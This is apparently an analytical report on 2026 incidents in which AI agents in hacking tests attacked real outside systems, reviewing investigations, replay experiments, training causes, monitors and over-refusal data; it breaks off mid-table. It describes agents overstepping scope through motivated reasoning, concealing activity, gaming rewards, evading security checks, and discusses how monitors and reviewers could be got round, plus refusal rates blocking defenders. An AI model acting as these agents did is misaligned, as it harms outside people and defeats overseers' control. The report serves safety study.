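In the Irregular figures, attacks occurred in six of the 141,006 reviewed runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This low rate isn't reassuring, because most of the runs probably never put an agent in the position that led to the attacks, with a live connection and no obvious way to finish the task. A meaningful rate would count only the runs that did, and Anthropic's accounts do not give that number.

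### A false statement about the internet, or no rule about using it

| | Irregular's exercises | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Open by mistake | Open on purpose, so that agents could download tools |
| What the prompt said about it | That there was none | Nothing to forbid using it against outsiders |
| Limits on targets | None | Some networks in scope and several systems out of scope |
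| Discovery | A search of old records, in one case about seven months later | A security alert during the test |

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been misinformed, so it "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones. This is fair as a point about the prompt, since someone who is told that a network is sealed will naturally look for another explanation when a real website appears on it.

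The UK incident weakens that defence. A misleading prompt can make it easier for a model to mistake real people for simulated ones, but Mythos 5 made this mistake without one. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them that the network was sealed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, both in the original incident and when AISI recreated the test, and that its justifications were invalid.

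Clearer limits would probably have helped in both tests. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions. How much an instruction like this helps depends on how recently the model read it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These results fit the criticism in Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* that relying on prompts to contain agents with internet access creates the conditions for misconduct.

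### Testing whether Mythos 5 believed its own account

Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real and wrote that publishing the package would in that case be an actual attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. It never seriously returned to the question. When security scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

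In July Anthropic accepted this reasoning as a sincere mistake. By 9 September it had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Anthropic relied mainly on reading what the model had done and written. It also used resampling, which means restarting the model from a point in the recorded run, often after editing what the model has just seen, to check whether it acts differently. Anthropic is less certain of the resampling results because they are sensitive to how the replays are set up.

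The change of mind rests on several results. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded this in about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise a real system, but seldom did so during an attack.

The timing also looks suspicious, because the model became less likely to acknowledge possible effects on real people as evidence grew that the internet was real. Anthropic paused the recording at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anyone real. Just after the model had committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by around action 250, and to near zero when the package went online, some 1,150 actions later.

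The most telling experiment replayed the point where Mythos 5 decided whether to continue the attack, and varied the evidence that the target was real. If the model had been attacking because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, stronger evidence should have made it less likely to continue. With stronger evidence, it mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued in about 45% of replays either way.

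When Anthropic added a line stating that the server was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. Apparently any remaining doubt was enough for the model to continue, and only a plain statement removed the doubt. The model read ambiguous evidence in whatever way let it finish the task, rather than simply knowing the server was live and not caring. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and others call it motivated reasoning.

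It is harder to establish whether the model was also being dishonest. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's output described it as real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

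Anthropic discovered this spring that it had accidentally trained on models' private written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because such training can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

### Recklessness without a mistaken belief

Suppose Mythos 5 had been sincere. An agent that isn't sure whether a target is real should still weigh what happens if it is wrong. If π is the chance that the target is real, H the harm an attack would then do, and G the value of completing the exercise, the attack is worthwhile only if

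(1 − π) × G > π × H

In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. At 5%, an attack makes sense only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times as bad as failing the exercise. Failing an exercise does almost no harm, while malicious software in a public registry can reach anyone who installs it, so the attack was reckless even by the model's own estimate. When Anthropic pointed out the inconsistency, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and kept the plan. Even at 1%, the attack would make sense only if the harm would be less than 99 times as bad as failing.

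Opus 4.7's behaviour shows that an agent can be reckless even when it doesn't think it is in a simulation. Its reasoning described the company's website and users as real. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the website from the exercise network and the names matched. In replays, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

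Evidence about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than evidence that the company was real. When Anthropic inserted a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, Opus 4.7 still engaged the real website in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A prompt that only explained which systems were real would therefore not have stopped it. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information and changed nothing. An explicit note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

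### Why the research model stopped

Of the three models, only the internal research model ended its attack after deciding that the target was real. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Hundreds of actions later, it came across a company name it recognised, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic called it the most recent of the three models and took its behaviour as grounds for "cautious optimism".

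The replays suggest that luck played a much larger part in the model's stopping. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, and it backed down in only 5.5% of attempts. Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced this to zero. When Anthropic instead wrote into the model's reasoning that the target was real, it backed down every time. The model was apparently willing to back down if it concluded that the company was real, but it couldn't be relied on to reach that conclusion.

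If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of having stopped after about 120 actions, though an agent can do a great deal of damage in that many. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic had much more success when it told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model discovered its target had gone, it quit within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit at that stage of its own run. It made eight attempts in all, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working.

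### Broken tasks

Several of these agents looked elsewhere because they couldn't finish the task as set. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 had lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had made more than 1,800 attempts on its intended target. At AISI, faulty prompts in some runs led agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Impossible tasks had also played a large part in the Hugging Face attack.

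Broken tasks can't be the whole cause, though. AISI found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the range properly. Mythos 5 chose the PyPI plan within its first 70 actions, when it could hardly have tried everything else. Repairing the tasks would remove a common reason to look for a way round the rules, but it would not teach an agent to respect them. Agents may also face impossible tasks in ordinary work, where passwords expire and servers go down.

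### What training contributed

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that ordinary training can produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a reward R for completing a task and loses P if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. Let a be its chance of success within the rules, b its chance if it breaks them, and d the chance that the monitor notices. In simplified form, breaking the rules pays when

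(b − a) × R > d × P

An agent can't complete an impossible task without cheating, so even a poor chance of cheating successfully can be worth taking if the monitor is weak. When the cheating earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning the agent used to dismiss the rule, even though nobody graded that reasoning. Baum adds that alignment training may not fix this, because an agent that can tell it apart from training that rewards completing tasks may learn to respect rules only during alignment training.

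Anthropic tested a related idea by deliberately training an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that were known to be exploitable, either because a model had exploited them in a training run or because a reviewer had found that they could be exploited. Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the UK and Hugging Face incidents, with another language model producing the results of its tool calls. The Opus-class model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

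Anthropic also ran the hacking scenarios on the same model before the extra training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, where the only way to the flag was to break into the company, the deliberately mistrained model did so in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

The comparison with the untrained original is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause this kind of misconduct, but it doesn't show that this caused the July incidents. The experiment used only faulty environments, whereas a review this April found faults in just over 10% of those in Anthropic's normal mix. The production models had a perfect score of zero in the simulation, but one of them, Mythos 5, had attacked real people and companies in July. A model can therefore pass this test and still be dangerous elsewhere.

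Anthropic looked for a cause in the training of Mythos 5 and did not find a definite one. Classifiers flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, whereas the rate would be expected to rise if training were strengthening it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes came mainly from computer-use tasks, some of which had no available solution, and Baum's argument predicts problems there. But this behaviour also became rarer during training. Baum's account may be right about particular environments without explaining Mythos 5's behaviour overall.

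There is stronger evidence about the training environments that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with early environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It released the second version because staff found it more usable, although it had done slightly worse in alignment tests. Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake. When it went back to a midpoint in the training and added a wider set of them, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

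### Newer models and the outside reviews

Anthropic's later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, do better than Mythos 5 but still not well. In a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In another test, agents could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in this test too, but its chart shows that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs.

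In the simulated tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The rates of harmful action may therefore overstate the danger to real people. They may also understate it, if the models behave better because they suspect their conduct is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

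AISI's investigation, published on 23 October alongside Anthropic's own study of the UK incident, gives a reason not to dismiss misconduct in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other providers' models showed similar results. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems sensible, given how readily Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation. AISI (2026) also holds that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and both organisations have since introduced new monitoring and stricter rules for evaluations.

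Almost all of this evidence comes from the organisations that built the models or ran the tests. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to review the Irregular incidents. Anthropic promised METR access to staff, confidential information and records from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks from September. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave its investigators. AISI said in August that it also intended to arrange a METR review and was still working out the scope. By early December, METR did not appear to have published findings from either review.

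## Production safeguards tested against the agents' behaviour

None of the agents that attacked outsiders in the tests at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI had cyber classifiers checking their work. Providers built those classifiers to stop people from misusing a model, but they might also stop an agent that starts hacking without being asked. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has little reason to refuse an innocent one, but a classifier checks what the model writes or does. An exploit for a Hugging Face server looks much the same whether a criminal asked for it or the agent decided to write it on its own.

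Wijk and colleagues, the METR and Redwood investigators, inadvertently tested OpenAI's cyber classifiers when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records. The classifiers caused problems, and OpenAI had to give the investigators access without them. Apparently the classifiers reacted to the material, although the investigators had no intention of hacking anyone.

After the attack, OpenAI tested four production safeguards. It applied three to existing outputs and records, and tested the fourth, the production harness and its instructions, in new runs.

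### Classifiers that recognise hacking

OpenAI reports that its misuse classifiers would have flagged the high-risk outputs that models produced in ExploitGym. It gives no catch rate and does not say how many of those outputs came from agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but this was outside the scope of their investigation.

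The result is believable, since OpenAI's default filters had already stopped most of GPT-5.5's ExploitGym runs before the first tool call. But it is weak evidence that the classifiers can pick out misaligned agents in particular. Every honest attempt at ExploitGym also involves writing an exploit, so the classifiers would have protected Hugging Face by making the test impossible to run, flagging the agents that stayed in their sandboxes along with those that left.

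A flag is more informative in ordinary work, because an agent filling in a spreadsheet has no reason to attack a package service, as one did in May. Actions that nobody asked for are harder to catch when they don't look like hacking. For example, the first message board required no exploit, and a classifier trained to spot malware might not flag a note asking for a missing file.

### The production harness and instructions

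OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has standing instructions that encourage it to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The agents in the July test had only short, generic instructions of the kind OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym, and used it to compare the two set-ups. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and instructions cut the rate to less than 1% of the baseline.

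It is unclear which product this result belongs to. One passage of OpenAI's technical report refers to Codex's harness. Another passage and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refer to ChatGPT's harness and describe a more than 100-fold drop. The two figures are equivalent, so they may come from the same experiment.

Whether a hundredfold drop is enough depends on the baseline, which OpenAI does not give. In the earlier example of 20,000 independent agents, if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outsider, a hundredfold cut lowers the chance of at least one attack from 86% to about 2%. But if each starts with a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of at least one attack is still 86% after the same cut.

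OpenAI also says only that the rate "can drop" this far, which suggests that the effect varied. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions. This matters because instructions can become less effective as a run goes on, and some of the July agents ran for days. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI attack, a reminder about scope worked much less well once Mythos 5 had taken a few more turns.

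It is also unclear which models OpenAI used in the new test. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used the research model, but OpenAI had stopped all use of it by 25 July. Unless OpenAI built and ran the test within a few days of discovering the attack, it must have used other models. The result would then be better evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol or its successors than about the research model.

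### Automatic review of tool calls

Codex also has a mode called auto-review, which OpenAI recommends to customers. Before an agent makes a tool call that needs elevated permissions, a second model examines the call and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless calls the reviewer would have flagged.

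Flagging most actions could be enough or far too little, depending on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack needs five dangerous steps and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of stopping each attempt. An agent that gets one attempt at each step succeeds 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If it gets ten attempts at each step, it succeeds about 57% of the time:

(1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.57

A recording of the July agents cannot show how they would have responded to a block, because no reviewer blocked them. They had plenty of time to try again and could tell each other what worked. GPT-6 Astra did accept a reviewer's rejection in OpenAI's later test, but it is a different model, and OpenAI trained it after learning some of the lessons of July.

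Asking for confirmation helps only if a person answers. In July, one agent paused because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. In a test with thousands of agents and no user watching, a person may never confirm, so blocking the action is the safer default.

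The reviewer might also have missed the message board. Agents could post there with the minimal permissions they needed to install software, and auto-review checks calls that need broader permissions.

### Monitors that read the agents' reasoning

In the last test, OpenAI examined the monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and its actions. It concluded that the monitoring system in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, these monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack.

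A day is enough time to stop a test. Agents first obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's server at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert even a few hours earlier could have prevented that. But agents had taken over the Modal customer's test environment 44 hours before they obtained those credentials. OpenAI does not give the exact time of its hypothetical alert, so it is unclear whether the monitors would have protected that customer too.

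An alert also has to lead to action. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided to let the test continue. Reasoning monitors could have given them more alarming evidence, since the agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task. It is unclear whether this evidence would have changed the decision.

The monitors depend on the agents continuing to write so openly. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents did not seem to expect a scorer to read their reasoning, and suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the monitors work partly because of that restraint, and a provider could make them less effective by penalising agents in training for what the monitors find in their reasoning.

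The records of actions are less reliable. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

### The advantage of hindsight

OpenAI tested its safeguards after it had learned what the agents did and had improved its monitors to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI would notice the same attack again, but weaker evidence that it would notice a new one.

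OpenAI already had reason to be careful about this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the attack, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. This is a sensible way to improve safeguards, but each new kind of failure has to happen once before a test can include it.

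The agents had not adapted to these safeguards either, since they had no practice against the reviewer or the new monitors and no message board for sharing what they learned about them. Yet they had often worked out how to get past security checks that blocked their next step. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) quotes METR's more demanding standard, that monitoring must withstand "deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" by OpenAI's own agents.

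In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI has since said it patched all the gaps that affected its production safeguards (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026), but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

OpenAI has also added layers of safeguards, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Probes monitor the model's internal activations, then a model reviews what the agent did, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond at the end. The company tests the system on both simulated attacks and recorded incidents. Simulated attacks are a better guide than recorded incidents to how the system handles unfamiliar behaviour, provided their designers think of things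 the monitors' builders did not.

### Blocking an agent at the edge of its sandbox

A hacking test needs a safeguard that allows hacking within the exercise and blocks it outside. Anthropic built a classifier for this in August. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape their test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

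Ending the task matters as much as the block, because it stops the agent from retrying. In the five-step example above, if 700 agents each had one attempt at each step and their chances were independent, there would be only about a 20% chance that any of them completed the attack. With ten attempts at each step, some of them would almost certainly succeed. Anthropic has not published the classifier's catch rate or false alarm rate. False alarms could be common in exercises where agents are supposed to scan their surroundings.

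Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the weakness of that approach. The July review missed the January break-in because Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI-run search. When Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal tests, it found no agent that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigured sandboxes, and models had taken advantage of the mistakes.

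If a flagged run simply gets a low score in training, the model may learn to evade the classifier instead of learning to stop probing the sandbox. Anthropic modified the classifier for training to avoid this, but does not explain how. One possible method is to discard flagged runs, which would not train the model to evade the classifier but would not train it to stop probing either.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks while it built this version. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

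### Rules about scope and tasks that can be solved

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in each prompt. The boundaries should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can turn out to be false, as it did in Irregular's exercises, and an agent that discovers this has to guess what else is false. An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

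Clear instructions would probably not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a written scope also gives a monitor a definite rule to check against, even if the agent ignores it. Anthropic wants testers to give the monitor the same scope as the agent. The monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the agent goes outside the scope.

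Testers also have to confirm that each exercise is solvable in principle. AISI has added similar checks, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and it now requires a justification for giving agents internet access. Solvability checks address the broken tasks behind many of the summer's incidents, but they are hard to apply to a benchmark like ExploitGym. The surest proof that a flaw is exploitable is a working exploit, and nobody may have one for the hardest tasks. If testers remove every task without a known solution, they lose some of the tasks that would show what a stronger model can do.

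Giving agents an acceptable way to stop may be more practical. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic's research model quit quickly in replays when told it could do so without penalty. The reward has to depend on the task really being broken, or a model could learn to give up on anything difficult. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which might have helped the agent that obeyed "GO".

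Anthropic's testing rules do not cover customers who use models with full safeguards, such as Fable 5. Partners with access to Mythos 5 are a harder case because that model also runs without cyber safeguards. In August, Anthropic was still developing rules for these partners.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, it also requires them on all other tool use. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

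The new rule reverses OpenAI's default in June, when the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. It would probably have required the responders on 27 June to pause ExploitGym, because they had confirmed that the agents were reaching other systems.

A response within an hour would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, where more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of credentials and the first command on a server. It would leave less margin in an attack as fast as the ShinyHunters affiliate's, which took about three hours. The delay before an alert can matter more than the response time after it. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its alert, but the unsanctioned activity had already gone on for up to three days.

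The rule will also be hard to follow if false alarms are common. If a test has 20,000 runs and one in 1,000 causes a false page, responders will receive 20 false pages, each of which could halt the work. People under that pressure tend to start dismissing alerts. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

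OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert, and ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Anthropic's sandbox classifier already ends the task without waiting for a person. Stopping automatically is easier to justify in a test, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, than in a product, where it could interrupt a customer's work.

### Whether agents behave when they expect to be caught

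The July attack was also an accidental test of deterrence, because the agents expected the scorer to catch and fail cheats. That expectation deterred them from the simplest cheat, submitting a calculated flag. Some warned new arrivals not to look at the calculated flags.

The agents did not go back to honest work or give up. Wijk and colleagues found that agents put considerable effort into concealment when they expected a check on their transcripts. Expecting a check therefore deterred the agents from a minor form of cheating but encouraged the much more harmful attack on Hugging Face.

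A small addition to the earlier model of deterrence helps explain why. An attacker weighs the chance of punishment, q, against the loss it would bring, L. Suppose that by spending effort e, an agent can lower the chance of punishment from q to r. Concealment is then worth the effort when

e < (q − r) × L

A larger penalty makes an attack less attractive to an agent, but it also gives the agent more reason to hide one. Hiding an attack only helps the agent if it lowers q, the probability of detection, which is a reason to keep monitors and their records where agents can't reach them.

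Penalties also stop deterring an agent that thinks it has already incurred them. Agents that had seen a calculated flag considered themselves "poisoned", meaning the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. Other agents cited this when recruiting them for experiments that would ruin an ordinary run. An agent with a score to protect could be more careful. One abandoned a risky experiment on the scorer minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the danger to its result outweighed the likely benefit.

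Training can also teach a model to tailor its output to whoever it thinks is checking. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments that had caused these behaviours.

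The July agents rarely thought about human observers, so none of this evidence shows how agents would respond if they expected a person to catch them and shut them down. The few that refused to take part gave other reasons. One wrote that it would not join because the attack was "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

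## Blocked defenders and verified access to hacking-capable models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without cyber classifiers, but safeguards hindered the people who investigated the break-in. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading models that providers sell as a service. According to Hugging Face, the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending the models large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control servers.

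The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran on the team's own machines, no stolen credentials or attack data left the company during the analysis. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, though it says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

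Soni and Singh, reporting for Reuters, describe fears that American safeguards will drive customers to Chinese models. A defender who switches may end up with a weaker tool. Security researchers at SentinelLabs tested several models on an eight-stage investigation of real malware, in which new evidence kept contradicting earlier conclusions. MalwareTips' *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* reports that only GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages. GLM-5.2 analysed individual pieces well but stalled, as did Claude Opus 4.8.

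### Why an investigator looks like an attacker

Suppose the log contains a command that reads a server's cloud credentials. An investigator pastes it into a chat and asks what it does and which accounts it could reach. An attacker whose script has just failed could ask the same question about the same command. The answer would help both, since a full reconstruction of an attack can serve as instructions for repeating it. Siddik makes a similar point about defensive material in general.

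In terms of probability, a classifier that reads a request should update its view of the sender like this:

odds of an attacker after reading = odds before × P(text | attacker) / P(text | investigator)

If attackers and investigators are equally likely to send the text, the fraction is 1 and the text doesn't change the odds that the sender is an attacker. A better classifier can't fix this, because the text has no information about which of them sent it. The context of a request sometimes helps (few attackers would submit 17,000 log entries), but attackers can copy that context once they learn it works.

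People have the same trouble. Rob Lee reports for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents left pieces of benchmark code on Hugging Face's machines. Responders could not tell this code from real rootkits (malware that hides an intruder), so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

Anyone can tell a model that their work is authorised, whether or not it is. GTG-1002's operators did this. A model that accepts the claim is easy to fool, but treating it as a warning sign penalises honest people for explaining themselves.

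### Refusals in a student competition

The best measurements of how much refusals hinder defenders come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live systems against professional hackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges between students and AI models from the 2025 competition. They used a program to search the models' answers for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to", and counted deflections and vague advice as refusals along with outright ones.

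| Exchanges | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| Securing a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. They also refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused prompts to remove these mentions, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt on a second attempt.

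The models in the study refused 50% of prompts that had both an offensive word and a claim of permission, but this is weak evidence because the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts. The general pattern is better supported. A classifier trained on the meaning of whole prompts predicted refusals much better than one that used only offensive words and claims of permission (0.827 against 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing). The models were apparently reacting to how closely a request resembled harmful material, and defenders' requests often resemble it closely.

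Campbell and colleagues describe their rates as upper bounds, because the program found more refusals than people did. In a check of 200 answers, it labelled 50% as refusals and human reviewers labelled 35%. But the program had labelled only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so the 200 were probably not typical. If half of them came from answers it had flagged and half from the rest, its 80% agreement with the reviewers implies that 35% of its flags were wrong and that it missed refusals in 5% of the answers it passed. Applied to the full set, these errors nearly cancel:

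0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 12%

The same correction would lower the 43.8% rate for securing a system to about 31%. The overall rate may therefore be about right, but the differences between tasks are probably smaller than they look.

Some of the study's prompts were also probably not defensive. In one example, a student preparing for a competition try-out asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, and refusing that request is not clearly a mistake.

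### Whether newer models do better

All three models in the study date from 2024. Alex Levinson, who co-wrote it and is now the competition's executive director, says that restrictions have tightened since then but that the team has not had a chance to repeat the test. The study's rates are a poor guide to current products because the 2024 models mostly refused as a result of their training, while providers now add separate classifiers.

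More recent evidence consists of individual cases. Willison (2026) relays security researcher Kate Moussouris's account of Fable 5 refusing to "review the code for security issues", a routine programming task. Anthropic has since allowed all users of Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that Fable would not discuss some academic papers and that OpenAI's safeguards were less restrictive. But OpenAI's classifiers also obstructed the METR and Redwood investigators when they analysed the agents' records.

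GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the SentinelLabs test shows that a hosted model can complete a malware investigation. It is weak evidence about refusals for ordinary customers, because SentinelLabs belongs to SentinelOne, a security company that works with OpenAI on defensive uses of its models. The same caution applies to the 2026 student competition, where Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents that worked with little human help and finished seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Newer models are much better at defence when their safeguards don't block the work, but no one has yet measured how often the safeguards block it.

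Refusals could do more damage as defenders hand work to agents. A student can reword a refused question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that a refused agent may fail silently, leave a system exposed and report that it has finished. Their argument that agents can't rephrase or try again looks dated, given how persistent agents are in 2026. But it would be unfortunate if defenders' agents usually got past blocks by learning to disguise their requests.

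### Trusted Access for Cyber

A provider that can't tell from a conversation who is asking can find out another way. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it began expanding the programme, aiming to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Early participants included US Bank and the security company Zscaler. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to AISI and its American counterpart for testing.

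By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Intended users | Work it allows | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
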